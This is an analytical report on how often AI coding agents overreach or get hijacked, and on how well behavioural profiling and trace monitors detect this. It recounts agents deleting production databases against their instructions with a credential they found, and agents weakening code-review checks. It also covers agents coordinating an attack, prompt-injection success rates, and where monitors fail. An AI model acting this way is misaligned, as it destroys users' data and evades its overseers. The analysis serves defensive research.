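On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, and also erased the backups. The details come from a long post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

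The incident began with a credential mismatch in a test environment. According to Gizmochina, the agent searched the code instead of asking for help, found an API token in a separate file and used it to delete a storage volume that held both the live data and the backups. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

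These reports don't mention an intruder or planted instructions. A masquerade detector on the developer's machine would have had very little evidence to use, since coding agents search through code all the time and the deletion was one request. Under the uniqueness method, a single unfamiliar command is far from enough to raise an alarm. The detector also has to wait for a full block of commands, and by then the database would probably have been gone.

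Railway's log might have looked different. Somebody had created the token for another purpose, and a profile of the requests made with it might have shown that it had never been used to delete a volume. In that log the agent was a new user of the token, which makes it a masquerader in the ordinary sense. The same incident can therefore be overreach in one log and a masquerade in another. An alarm at Railway would still have prevented the loss only if it had delayed the request.

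Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case, in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives. This case and PocketOS don't give a base rate, because we have no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### How often do agents overreach?

For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers at the research organisation Transluce collected 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and their own work. A language model judged each session against a detailed rubric, and a second model challenged every case the first had called severe. The researchers report severe "monitor evasion" in 1.9% of sessions, or about 160 if the figure applies to all 8,600. Monitor evasion means that the agent weakened a check on its own work without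 the user's permission. In one example, an agent removed the rule that someone must review changes to the main copy of the code, added its own changes, and put the rule back.

This is probably the best available figure for overreach in ordinary use, but it isn't very firm. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because his sessions had explicit rules about code review. If he contributed only a small share of the sessions, the rate for everyone else is about 1%. Many sessions had no review process to evade, so the rate among sessions that had one must be higher. Some users also seemed content for the agent to skip the usual process. But the study didn't count every kind of overreach, such as using a key meant for another task when no check blocked it.

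Anthropic has monitored its own models with a different unit, the completion, which is one response from the model. A session can contain many of them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

| Behaviour | Share of completions |
|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction | under 0.01% |
| Giving a subagent (a helper agent) extra permissions | under 0.01% |
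| Transferring data without authorisation | under 0.0002% |

These figures are far lower than Transluce's 1.9%, but the difference in units could account for much of the gap. If every session has 100 completions and at most one of them is bad, 0.01% of completions is 1% of sessions. The figures also include only what the monitor caught. Newer monitors missed a serious incident involving Claude Mythos 5 when Anthropic tested them on it, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat its real target as a simulation.

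The same digest shows why test results can't be used to estimate these rates. In a test of destructive behaviour, the rate was 18–25% for Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test used prefill, which usually means that testers write the start of the model's response. Such a test can help to compare models, but working agents don't normally start a task with a bad decision already partly made.

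### What a classifier's blocks can tell

Auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents, or about 40. It is tempting to read a figure like this as the base rate of dangerous actions, but Anthropic counts it as the false alarm rate. With A as the share of units that raise an alarm, and p, D and F as before, the relationship is:

```
A = pD + (1 − p)F

p = (A − F) / (D − F)
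```

The classifier missed 17% of a separate set of dangerous actions, so D is about 83%. The estimated base rate is zero if all 40 blocked calls were harmless, because A then equals F, and 0.48% if all 40 were dangerous, which would mean about 48 dangerous calls in the 10,000. The true rate could be anywhere between the two, and finding it would require examining each blocked call. The base rate is hard to measure when bad actions are rare, because a small error in F can be larger than p.

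The same problem applies to Transluce's judges. If they wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless sessions as severe, about half of the 1.9% would be false positives. The second model's challenge was meant to prevent such errors.

Counting blocked calls per session doesn't show how often masquerades happen either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included at least one blocked call. With a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call and 26 checked calls in a session, false alarms alone would produce that figure.

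The detection rate is also uncertain, because it depends on which bad actions researchers test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harsher test than Anthropic's own, with 128 scenarios that varied how many objects a task covered and how risky the environment was.

| Bad actions given to the classifier | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overreach by agents at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
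| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in a study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Actions beyond the agent's authority in the harsher test | 142 | 81% |

The 17% comes from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Actions beyond the agent's authority made up 56% of the harsher test (142 of 253) because the scenarios were built to provoke them. Neither that 56% nor the 4.74% of masquerader blocks in the 2001 experiment is an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

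Anthropic also looked for actual harm by having a model grade the severity of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged. The model found production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 2.4% of flagged sessions using auto mode and 6.3% of those in which users approved actions by hand. Anthropic's post doesn't give the share of sessions that the pipeline flagged, so the rates for all sessions can't be calculated from it. If the pipeline flagged one session in 100 and caught all the serious harm, those rates would be 0.024% and 0.063%.

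The choice of denominator matters even more for rarer events. In its study of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. It found four incidents involving seven runs, or about 1.5 runs per 100 million transcripts. An earlier search covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts from hacking exercises in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search found six of the seven runs, or one per 23,500 transcripts, a rate about 3,000 times as high. Neither figure is a deployment rate, since the model had been told to hack something and ran without its usual safeguards. Both also exclude failed attempts.

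### How often do planted instructions work?

An attacker who plants instructions hijacks an agent only if the agent reads them and then obeys:

```
share of sessions hijacked = share that meet planted instructions
                             × share of those in which the agent obeys
```

Benchmarks measure how often the agent obeys an attacker. The testing company Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of its Codex agent, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. With both products' safeguards switched off, the success rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since changed its safeguard, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

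The 720 attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent attacks. Counting each scenario once, zero successes rule out a success rate above about 4%, by the 3/n rule from earlier. If all 720 attempts had been independent, the limit would be about 0.4%. A determined attacker would also keep trying new scenarios.

Every run in that benchmark contained an attack, whereas most working sessions presumably contain none. Published counts of how often agents meet planted instructions in ordinary use are hard to find. Such a count would also depend on the type of detector. If an agent reads a planted instruction but ignores it, a filter that scans incoming text should still count the session as an attack, but the session is harmless for a detector that scores the agent's actions, because the agent issued no harmful commands.

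### Why an average can mislead

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day and 0.1% of them go bad, an average of one a day. If sessions go bad independently, the company will have no bad sessions on about 37% of days and six or more on about one day in 1,700.

The same average could come from 999 days without a bad session and one final day on which all 1,000 sessions go wrong. Every alarm on the first 999 days would be false and every alarm on the last day would be real, so precision averaged over the whole period would not describe either kind of day.

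Agents are more likely than people to make the same mistake at the same time, because many of them may share one model, one harness and one set of instructions. After an update or reading the same poisoned web page, fifty copies of an agent might all misread a request in the same way on the same morning, which is unlikely to happen with fifty employees. When OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a hacking test, about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined one attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

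Real cases probably lie between full independence and total failure. If ρ is the correlation between any two of N sessions, the number of bad sessions in a day has this variance:

```
variance = N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)
```

For the company above, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance 11 times as large, so 1,000 such sessions provide about as much evidence about the base rate as 91 independent ones. The measurements above also show signs of clustering. Four of Anthropic's seven break-in runs attacked the same target, and nearly half of Transluce's severe cases came from one user.

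Shared failures also weaken any detector that compares an account with its neighbours. If an update makes every agent start searching for spare keys, an agent that does so looks like all the others.

### A plausible range

The ranges below are estimates, and they combine the published figures with guesses about what nobody has published. The unit is one agent session.

| What makes a session bad | Estimated share of sessions | Roughly |
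|---|---|---|
| Serious overreach, harmful or not | 0.1% to 2% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 |
| Overreach with production-level harm | 0.002% to 0.06% | 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 1,600 |
| A successful hijacking | 0.000001% to 0.006% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 17,000 |
| Use of a stolen credential | 0.00004% to 0.004% | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 20,000 |

The upper end of the range for serious overreach is Transluce's rate. The lower end is based on Anthropic's ceiling of 0.01% of completions and an assumed ten completions per session. The range for production-level harm is based on the assumption that Anthropic's pipeline flagged between 0.1% and 1% of sessions and missed no serious harm.

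The range for hijacking is wide because how often sessions contain planted instructions is a guess. The range assumes that between one session in 100,000 and one in 1,000 contains them, and that the agent obeys them between 0.1% and 6% of the time. An agent that reads strangers' email all day could easily exceed the upper end, while one that only runs a company's own tests might never encounter an attack.

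For stolen credentials, the lower estimate is based on data about human users. The US supercomputing centre had 11 successful attacks in about four years, or about one per two million user-days if all of its roughly 17,000 users were active daily. The upper estimate assumes that agents' keys are stolen a hundred times as often, which is another guess. There is too little evidence to estimate even roughly how often people misuse an agent's account. A swapped model affects every session after the swap, so a rate per session would mean little.

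Serious overreach would be more than 15 times as common as hijacking or credential theft, even comparing the low end of its range with the high end of theirs. The most common problem is therefore likely to be overreach, in which the actor and the goal both stay the same.

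## Do agents behave steadily enough to have a profile?

Researchers can often identify the model behind an agent from its actions, in some tests more than 90% of the time. But masquerade detection on a lent credential usually requires identifying whose work the agent is doing, and there is much less evidence about that.

### Three kinds of variation

An agent's behaviour can vary in three ways that affect a profile:

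- One agent working for one person issues different commands on different tasks, and even on repeated runs of the same task.
- Two people who use the same agent may get different behaviour from it, because they give it different work or word their instructions differently.
- Two models may approach the same task differently, and so may one model in two harnesses.

To notice that somebody else is directing Alice's agent, a detector needs the differences between people to stand out from the agent's own variation. A simple way to measure this is:

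```
separation = (average score of other people's sessions − average score of the owner's)
             / standard deviation of the owner's scores
```

The next table assumes bell-shaped scores with the same spread for everyone, and a threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate.

| Separation | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 95% |

The best methods in the 2001 experiment caught about 30% of masqueraders' blocks at that false alarm rate, which corresponds to a separation of about 1.8. Delegating work to an agent could reduce the separation in two ways. The numerator shrinks if everyone's work passes through the same model and loses some of their personal habits, and the denominator, the spread of the scores, grows if the agent takes on more varied work than its owner did by hand. Doubling the spread would halve a separation of 3 to 1.5 and cut the detection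 rate from 75% to 20%.

Differences between models affect this fraction only when the masquerader brings a different model, but they are what most published studies measure.

### Telling models and harnesses apart

Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in existing software, using 278 to 499 publicly archived traces per agent. Oderinwale reduced each trace to a sequence of actions, such as searching, reading a file, editing and running a test, and merged actions that often occurred together into longer units. A classifier using these sequences identified the right agent for 85.7% of new traces, against 11.1% by chance. One marked habit was reading one file straight after another, which accounted for 60% of Claude 4's transitions between actions.

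Accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points when the test traces came from tasks not in the training data. The classifier had therefore learned the agents' habits rather than the solutions to particular bugs. But every task was a bug fix, so it isn't clear that the same habits would show when an agent writes documentation or sets up a server.

The comparison also mixes models with harnesses. Seven of the ten agents ran in a harness called SWE-agent, and the other three each had their own. The classifier identified two of those three, Agentless and Moatless, almost perfectly, but it may have been recognising the harness rather than the model. Within SWE-agent, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were the easiest to confuse.

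Oderinwale measured the differences between agents using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two agents use each action with the same frequency as each other and 1 when they have no actions in common. The divergence averaged 0.518 between generations of the same model family and was 0.533 for one model in two harnesses. It was only 0.250 between Claude 3.7 and a small model trained on its traces. By this measure, changing the harness changes an agent's behaviour about as much as changing the model's generation. However, the harness figure comes from a single model, Claude 3.5, and one of its two harnesses was Agentless, which follows a largely fixed procedure.

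*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a fixed set of tasks and is meant to let customers check that a provider is serving the model it advertises. The customer's agent does three small coding jobs, each in two versions. In one version, the tests fail the first time with a temporary error, and the method records whether the agent retries at once, looks for the cause or changes the code. In another, a test contradicts the user's instructions. The six runs together produce 272 measurements, which the method compares with earlier samples from each known model.

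The researchers tested 24 models in three harnesses, with separate reference samples for each harness.

| Harness | Correctly identified among 24 known models | Known model correctly accepted | Unknown model wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 75.8% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 70.8% | 11.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 73.0% | 12.3% |

The last two columns come from a harder test in which some models were missing from the references. Between 24% and 29% of checks on a known model failed to confirm its identity. Treating each failure as a sign of a swapped model would therefore raise a false alarm in about one in four of these checks. A different split of the calibration data reduced wrong acceptances to 2.5%, but the method then confirmed only 58.8% of the known models.

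Because each harness had its own references, these results don't show that a model remains recognisable when its harness changes. The tester must also control the tasks, so the method can't be run on an agent's ordinary work. *AgentTrace* (2026) has the same limitation, since it identifies models by how they repair tool calls that the tester makes fail.

Because a defender under attack can't set the attacker's agent a test, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that make the agent fill in forms before it can get what look like valuable credentials. They picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs. They tested the part of the system that recognises writing style on harnesses or kinds of task it hadn't seen. But much of the accuracy came from agents naming their model when a service required it, and a rule that used only these declarations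 was right in 89% of runs.

To identify harnesses, the same team relied on technical quirks. A decoy service can leave a request unanswered to see how long the harness waits, or send a fake password to see whether the harness masks part of it before the model reads it. These tests identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. Pasquini and colleagues found that the harness influenced an agent's choices much less than the model did. This seems to conflict with Oderinwale's result, but harnesses such as OpenCode and Claude Code leave many more choices to the model than Agentless does.

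Trace, an earlier method that Pasquini and colleagues describe, is closer to masquerade detection because it uses the shell commands that an attacking agent runs on a decoy machine. It identified the right model family in 98% of sessions, but there were only seven candidate models, each from a different family, and all the sessions came from one hacking scenario.

Agents can also be recognised from their ordinary work. *AgenTag* (2026) attributes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code with a written description. It reached an F1 score of 0.96 on a collection that included 33,580 pull requests by coding agents. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number, with 1 as the maximum. Giving each agent equal weight lowers the score to 0.84, so the less common agents were probably harder to recognise. The descriptions contributed most to the score and the code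 added little, which is discouraging for a detector that only has commands. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports an F1 of up to 0.96 for telling apart 14 models browsing the web, using only their actions on the page.

The three studies with the most detailed tests varied different things:

| Study | Tasks | Harnesses | Instructions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oderinwale | Bug fixes, including new ones | Four, largely tied to the model | No separate comparison | Several generations of Claude |
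| Wang and colleagues | The same small jobs each time | Three, with separate references | Order to hide the model's identity | Several successive releases |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Attacks, including new kinds | Included unfamiliar ones | Order to give a false name | 15, identified by version |

None of them compared different people using the same agent.

### Running the same task twice

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can take different actions each time it does the same task. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measured this by having four models each answer 200 questions ten times. Over ten runs of a question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 2.3 different sequences of actions on average, Gemini 3 Pro used 3.2, and Llama 3.1 70B used 4.2.

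Longer tasks give an agent more chances to diverge from its usual route. Suppose it makes its usual choice 95% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps. It would follow its usual route through a five-step task in 77% of runs. Claude 4 averaged about 65 steps per task in Oderinwale's data, and the agent would follow its usual route through a task of that length in 4% of runs.

Some of the variation comes from the agent's surroundings, such as a website that returns different search results. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) removes this source with 19 tasks whose simulated tools always give the same output for the same input. It measures the order of the tools separately from the consistency of their arguments. A log without arguments, such as the 2001 data, would show only the order.

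Two orders of tool calls can also be equally normal. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinic's agent that handles a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort. The agent can call the orthopaedics and psychiatry tools in either order. A profile of transitions, such as DuMouchel's, would treat the less common order as somewhat suspicious. TraceAegis arranges tools in levels and allows two tools on the same level to swap places once both orders have appeared in normal traces. It never discards a relation it has learned, so the set of sequences it accepts as normal can only expand.

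Random variation in command order is a bigger problem for sequence matching than for naive Bayes, because naive Bayes profiles use counts, which don't depend on order. A change in the task is a problem for both methods.

### When the model changes

A human user doesn't acquire a new set of habits overnight, but an agent can when its owner or supplier upgrades the model. Oderinwale's data includes four versions of Claude in the same harness:

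| Model | Searched or read at least twice before editing | Ran a test within five steps of an edit | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 19% | 88% | 17.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 36% | 90% | 32.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 97% | 18% | 33.6 |
| Claude 4 | 100% | 0% | 64.8 |

If Alice's agent had moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, most of its sessions would have differed from the old profile, even though Alice was still using it for the same work. The fall in testing may be partly due to labelling, because the newer models did much of their work through the shell, where the analysis might not have recognised every test. A masquerade detector that monitors shell commands would still have registered a large change.

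Smaller upgrades can matter too. In an additional test, Wang and colleagues used three successive releases of GLM and three versions of Qwen. Their method identified the versions with 100% accuracy in OpenCode and 97.2% in mini-swe-agent. The differences that let a classifier tell versions apart could also make an upgraded agent look unlike its earlier version.

An operator who knows the date of an upgrade can start a new profile. Agents issue commands so quickly that Alice's agent, in the earlier example, would fill a new training history in less than three days. But those commands might all come from one or two tasks, and a profile built from them could be wrong as soon as she moved on to a third. Operators may also not know about every change. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of ways to identify models, lists changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions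 from the supplier or operator) and gradual drift in the model among the things that can disturb a behavioural fingerprint.

Upgrades also affect many accounts at once. If a company's thousand agents switch models on the same morning, they may all trigger alarms by no longer matching their old profiles, and the security staff will struggle to pick out a real intruder among them.

### Fixed-purpose agents and general ones

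Some people who monitor agents for a living think agents are easier to profile than humans. In *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a talk at the [un]prompted security conference in March, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described a detector for Agentforce, the platform on which Salesforce's customers build and run agents. The detector reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading the prompts' text.

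According to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (2026), a written summary based on the talk's transcript, the detector keeps separate profiles for the user, the agent and the customer's organisation. Its measurements include how often an agent queries the database, how much data it retrieves and whether it reads fields that agents rarely access. The speakers reported far fewer false positives from profiles of agents than from profiles of users alone, because an agent's logic is "more constrained and predictable than human behavior". They also advised customers to expect noisy results for about a new agent's first 14 days.

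The small number of alerts is weaker evidence than it looks. Thirty alerts among 1.8 million prompts is one per 60,000 prompts, but it is also one per 400 agents, since about 12,000 are active on the platform each day. More importantly, an operator can get almost any number of alerts by moving the threshold, and a program that picked 30 prompts at random would produce the same ratio. The summary gives no detection rate or precision, and the team was still working on a way to record which alerts had been correct.

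Still, the claim about predictability is plausible for the agents on this platform, because a customer usually builds an agent for a particular job and gives it a limited set of tools. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide to finding anomalies in the company's logs, similarly describes the activity of integration accounts, which connect one program to another, as a predictable, steady stream around the clock. It also recommends new baselines when a person's role changes, and warns that using one account for two purposes adds noise. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, describes a related trial that groups agents by more than 30 measurements of their behaviour and looks for those that don't fit.

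The opposing argument is that many agents have no useful baseline, because their behaviour depends on each new request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may act differently even on apparently identical prompts, which supports this argument, as do the results from repeated runs. A general coding agent might fix a bug in the morning, move a database at noon and draft a report in the afternoon. Its behaviour could change sharply from one task to the next without anything being wrong.

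Oderinwale's data includes Claude 3.5 in two harnesses, one with a largely fixed procedure and one that lets the model choose the steps. Comparing the two does not fully support either side.

| | Agentless (fixed procedure) | SWE-agent (model chooses) |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps per task | 13.0 | 32.7 |
| Distinct procedures that cover 90% of its activity | 1 | 42 |
| Next action predicted correctly | 82% | 50% |
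| Next action predicted by a simple baseline | 31% | 18% |

The model was steady in one harness and much less so in the other, although it did the same kind of work in both. Predictability therefore depends heavily on how people deploy an agent, and a claim about "agents" in general is likely to be wrong for many of them. The model was still somewhat predictable in the general harness, since 50% is well above the baseline. But the tasks were all bug fixes, and the spread would presumably be wider for an agent that does all kinds of work.

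*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) similarly identifies agents from patterns in the network traffic between them and their users, with an average F1 of 0.82. Most agents were easy to identify, but the method often confused general-purpose agents with one another.

A fixed-purpose agent is the better candidate for a profile, but its profile can reveal only a limited amount. Suppose every employee uses the same agent to file expenses, and it always reads a receipt, checks the policy and submits a claim. Its behavior varies little from run to run, but it also hardly differs between employees. A detector might notice if the agent started reading salary records, but it would have little chance of noticing that Bob was filing a claim through Alice's login.

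The differences between people may be larger with a general coding agent, because people work on different projects. If Alice's project uses Python and Bob's uses JavaScript, their agents will run different test commands. The detector could then separate Alice from Bob, but only by recognising their projects. It would raise an alarm when Alice changed projects and miss a colleague on the same project who used her credentials. Maxion had the same worry about the 2001 data.

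### A style that every customer shares

A model's habits show up in the activity of everyone who uses it. Suppose all 50 people in an office use the same coding agent, and a detector has learned that Alice's account tends to read many files in a row before it edits anything. Her 49 colleagues' accounts show the same habit, and so will an outsider who steals her credential and runs the same agent. The more her profile consists of such habits, the more easily the detector will mistake these people for her.

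A naive Bayes detector that compares Alice with her colleagues would give little weight to these shared habits, as in the earlier `grep` example. The remaining evidence would come from what Alice asks the agent to do. A detector trained only on Alice's history cannot distinguish her habits from the model's.

Salesforce's team had a related problem with a measure of query complexity, which they built because they expected data thieves to need complicated database queries. It failed because the agents write the queries themselves, so the complexity mostly reflected how the agent was designed and revealed little about the intentions of the person using it. The summary of the talk doesn't say how the team tested the measure.

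A hijacked agent is also likely to keep its model's style. When Wang and colleagues told six models to hide or change their stated identity, their method still identified all of them correctly in OpenCode, and its accuracy in mini-swe-agent fell only from 97.2% to 91.7%. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents told to give a false name still wrote in a recognisable way. Those agents were carrying out attacks, so a harmful goal doesn't remove the style either.

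Neither study used planted instructions to redirect an agent during ordinary work, so this evidence is indirect. But the same model still chooses the words and commands after a hijacking, and there is no obvious reason for its habits to disappear. A check of the model's identity would therefore not detect the hijacking.

Recognising a model can still help when the actor has changed, as with a stolen key or a swapped model. It helps less against thieves if most people use one of a few popular agents, because many thieves will then happen to use the same agent as their victims.

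### Does the person leave a mark?

Two people may direct the same agent in recognisably different ways. One gives it a long specification and waits, while the other asks for one small change at a time and checks each result. These styles could affect the agent's commands, for example by making the agent work longer between the first person's requests.

Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Principal Trait Analysis*, come closest to measuring such differences. They used 2,774 sessions from SWE-Chat, a collection of professional developers' conversations with coding agents, all from developers with at least two sessions. One language model looked for traits in the developers' behaviour, such as how much control they gave the agent or how they described a failure. Another scored every session from 1 to 5 on each trait. The final list favoured traits that varied a lot between developers.

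The average scores stayed flat or fell slightly over successive sessions, which Ikram and colleagues take as a sign that developers don't change much. This is weak evidence that each developer has a stable style, because an average can stay flat while individuals move in opposite directions. The scores were also rough. In a check on student conversations, two human raters gave the same score 43% of the time, and the model gave the same score as one of them 26% of the time and as the other 33% of the time.

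Another problem is that the study's traits describe how the developer talks to the agent, while a masquerade detector that uses shell logs has to work from what the agent does afterwards. A strong personal style in the prompts could disappear when the model turns them into commands such as `grep` and `pytest`.

A direct test would repeat Schonlau and colleagues' experiment with many people using one agent, all with the same model version, harness and system prompt. The researchers would log only the agent's commands, build a profile for each person, and insert blocks of commands from one person's log into another's.

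This would take a manageable amount of data. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of how people use coding agents, found an average of more than nine requests per session and about 11 tool calls per request, or roughly 100 tool calls per session. If each were a shell command, an average session would fill one block, and a training history of 5,000 commands would take about 50 sessions.

The experiment would need a second part to separate the effect of the person from the effect of the project. Twenty people could each write instructions for the same 20 tasks, and the agent could carry out each person's instructions for each task five times, for 2,000 sessions in total. Differences between the five runs would show the agent's random variation, and differences between the 20 people on one task would show how much their instructions matter. At the $1.19 per task that Oderinwale reports for Claude 4, running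 the model would cost about $2,400.

If a detector could tell people apart on their own projects but not on the shared tasks, it would be picking up differences between the projects. If it could tell them apart on both, the agent's commands would vary recognisably with the person directing it, and masquerade detection could work roughly as its inventors intended. If it failed on both, the log would contain too little information about who directed the agent, and a better scoring formula wouldn't help much.

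Nobody seems to have published such an experiment as of December 2026. Existing collections could provide a start, but they have gaps. TraceLab's public data gives each user a consistent pseudonym, which is essential for building profiles. To protect privacy, it omits the text of tool inputs and outputs, which for a shell tool includes the commands. SWE-Chat links its sessions to individual developers, but at least two sessions per developer is far fewer than the 50 or so needed for a training history of the old length.

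## How do detectors of hijacked agents perform when attacks are rare?

At a 2% attack rate, most of the detectors tested on hijacked agents in 2026 would raise between two and eighteen false alarms for each attack they caught. Their published scores look much better, largely because attacks make up so much of the test sets.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki audited eleven evaluations of detectors that score agent traces. In the test sets that included harmless traces, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six didn't test the detector on data from a second source. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed some detectors.

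*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) uses a data set with 3,797 attacked sessions and 605 harmless ones, so a detector that flagged every session would have a precision of 86%.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis, their detector of abnormal tool-call sequences, on roughly equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces. Its F1 was 0.93 in a clinic and 0.96 in corporate procurement. If its precision and detection rate in the clinic were both 93%, its false alarm rate was about 7%. At those rates, if 2% of traces were abnormal, only 21% of the traces it flagged would be abnormal.

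### What the detectors read

Abbasi and colleagues built several simple detectors to see how much such evaluations hide. Three of them are close relatives of command profiling, because they see roughly what the 2001 detectors saw:

- The **behaviour detector** uses ten measurements of a trace, such as its length, the number of different tools and the average length of the tools' outputs.
- The **combined detector** adds a count of how often the agent called each tool. Like the behaviour detector, it gives each measurement a weight and adds them up.
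- The **sequence detector** is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order, along with the same ten measurements.

Unlike a masquerade detector, all three learn from labelled attacks. This should make their task easier, since they don't have to treat everything unusual as suspicious.

The other detectors use content. The full-text detector uses the words in every argument and tool output, including the planted instructions. The step-text detector converts the text of each step into a list of numbers and processes those lists in order. It copies the design of *DriftNet* (2026), a published detector whose code wasn't available.

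The team also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. For each action in a trace, it gives a language model the original request and the earlier actions, and the model judges whether the action serves some aim other than the user's. The model receives tool names and arguments but not the tools' outputs, so its input doesn't include the planted text. The team ran AlignmentCheck with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a commercial one, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

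*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides the main benchmark. A language model wrote all 12,536 traces, which cover email, banking, web, coding and medical work. In 5,536 of them the agent obeys a planted instruction, and in 1,500 it reads one and refuses. Another 1,500 are "hard negatives", harmless traces that look like attacks, for example because they mention an audit address at the user's own company. The remaining 4,000 are ordinary work.

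The second benchmark, AgentDojo, contains recorded runs by five language models. The team used 2,294 runs in which the attacker achieved their goal and 392 runs with no attack.

### Precision at a 2% attack rate

The team set each trained detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacked traces in the training data. They then measured its detection and false alarm rates on 831 attacked and 825 harmless AgentDrift traces, and used these rates to calculate its precision at lower attack rates. For the monitor, they used its own rule, which flags a trace if the monitor flags any step.

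| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 77% |
| Monitor, open model | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Monitor, commercial model | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

When attacks are rare, most of the combined detector's alarms would be false, despite its AUROC of 0.879. Among 1,000 sessions with 20 hijackings, it would raise about 15 real alarms and 188 false ones, or 12.2 false alarms for each real one. If only one session in 1,000 were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%, or about 250 false alarms for each real one.

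The sequence detector has only a slightly higher AUROC, but it raises fewer than a quarter as many false alarms. Among the same 1,000 sessions, it would raise about 14 real alarms and 44 false ones. If 0.006% of sessions were successfully hijacked, the top of the range estimated earlier, it would still raise about 1,100 false alarms for each real one.

The full-text detector raised no false alarms on 825 harmless traces, but that sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of about 0.4%. At a 0.1% attack rate, its precision could therefore be below 20%. Its results on AgentDojo also give good reason to doubt that it had learned to recognise hijackings at all.

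### Which harmless traces are in the test?

A detector's false alarm rate is an average over different kinds of harmless work. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary traces and 38.7% of hard negatives, so its precision depends on how many of each the test includes.

| Harmless traces in the test | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work only | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives, as in the main test | 7.6% |
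| Hard negatives only | 3.9% |

Precision varies threefold across the three rows, even though the attack rate and the detector are the same. A finance department whose agents handle urgent transfers and audit requests all day might be closer to the bottom row than the top one. An organisation can't work out its own precision from a published false alarm rate unless it knows how similar its harmless work is to the harmless work in the test.

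The detection rate is also an average over different kinds of attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a simple classifier that caught 55.4% of the attacks in AgentDrift. It caught 88.0% of those in which the agent kept serving the attacker once hijacked, 23.1% of those in which the agent waited before obeying, and only 8.2% of those in which the agent complied for a step or two and then returned to its task.

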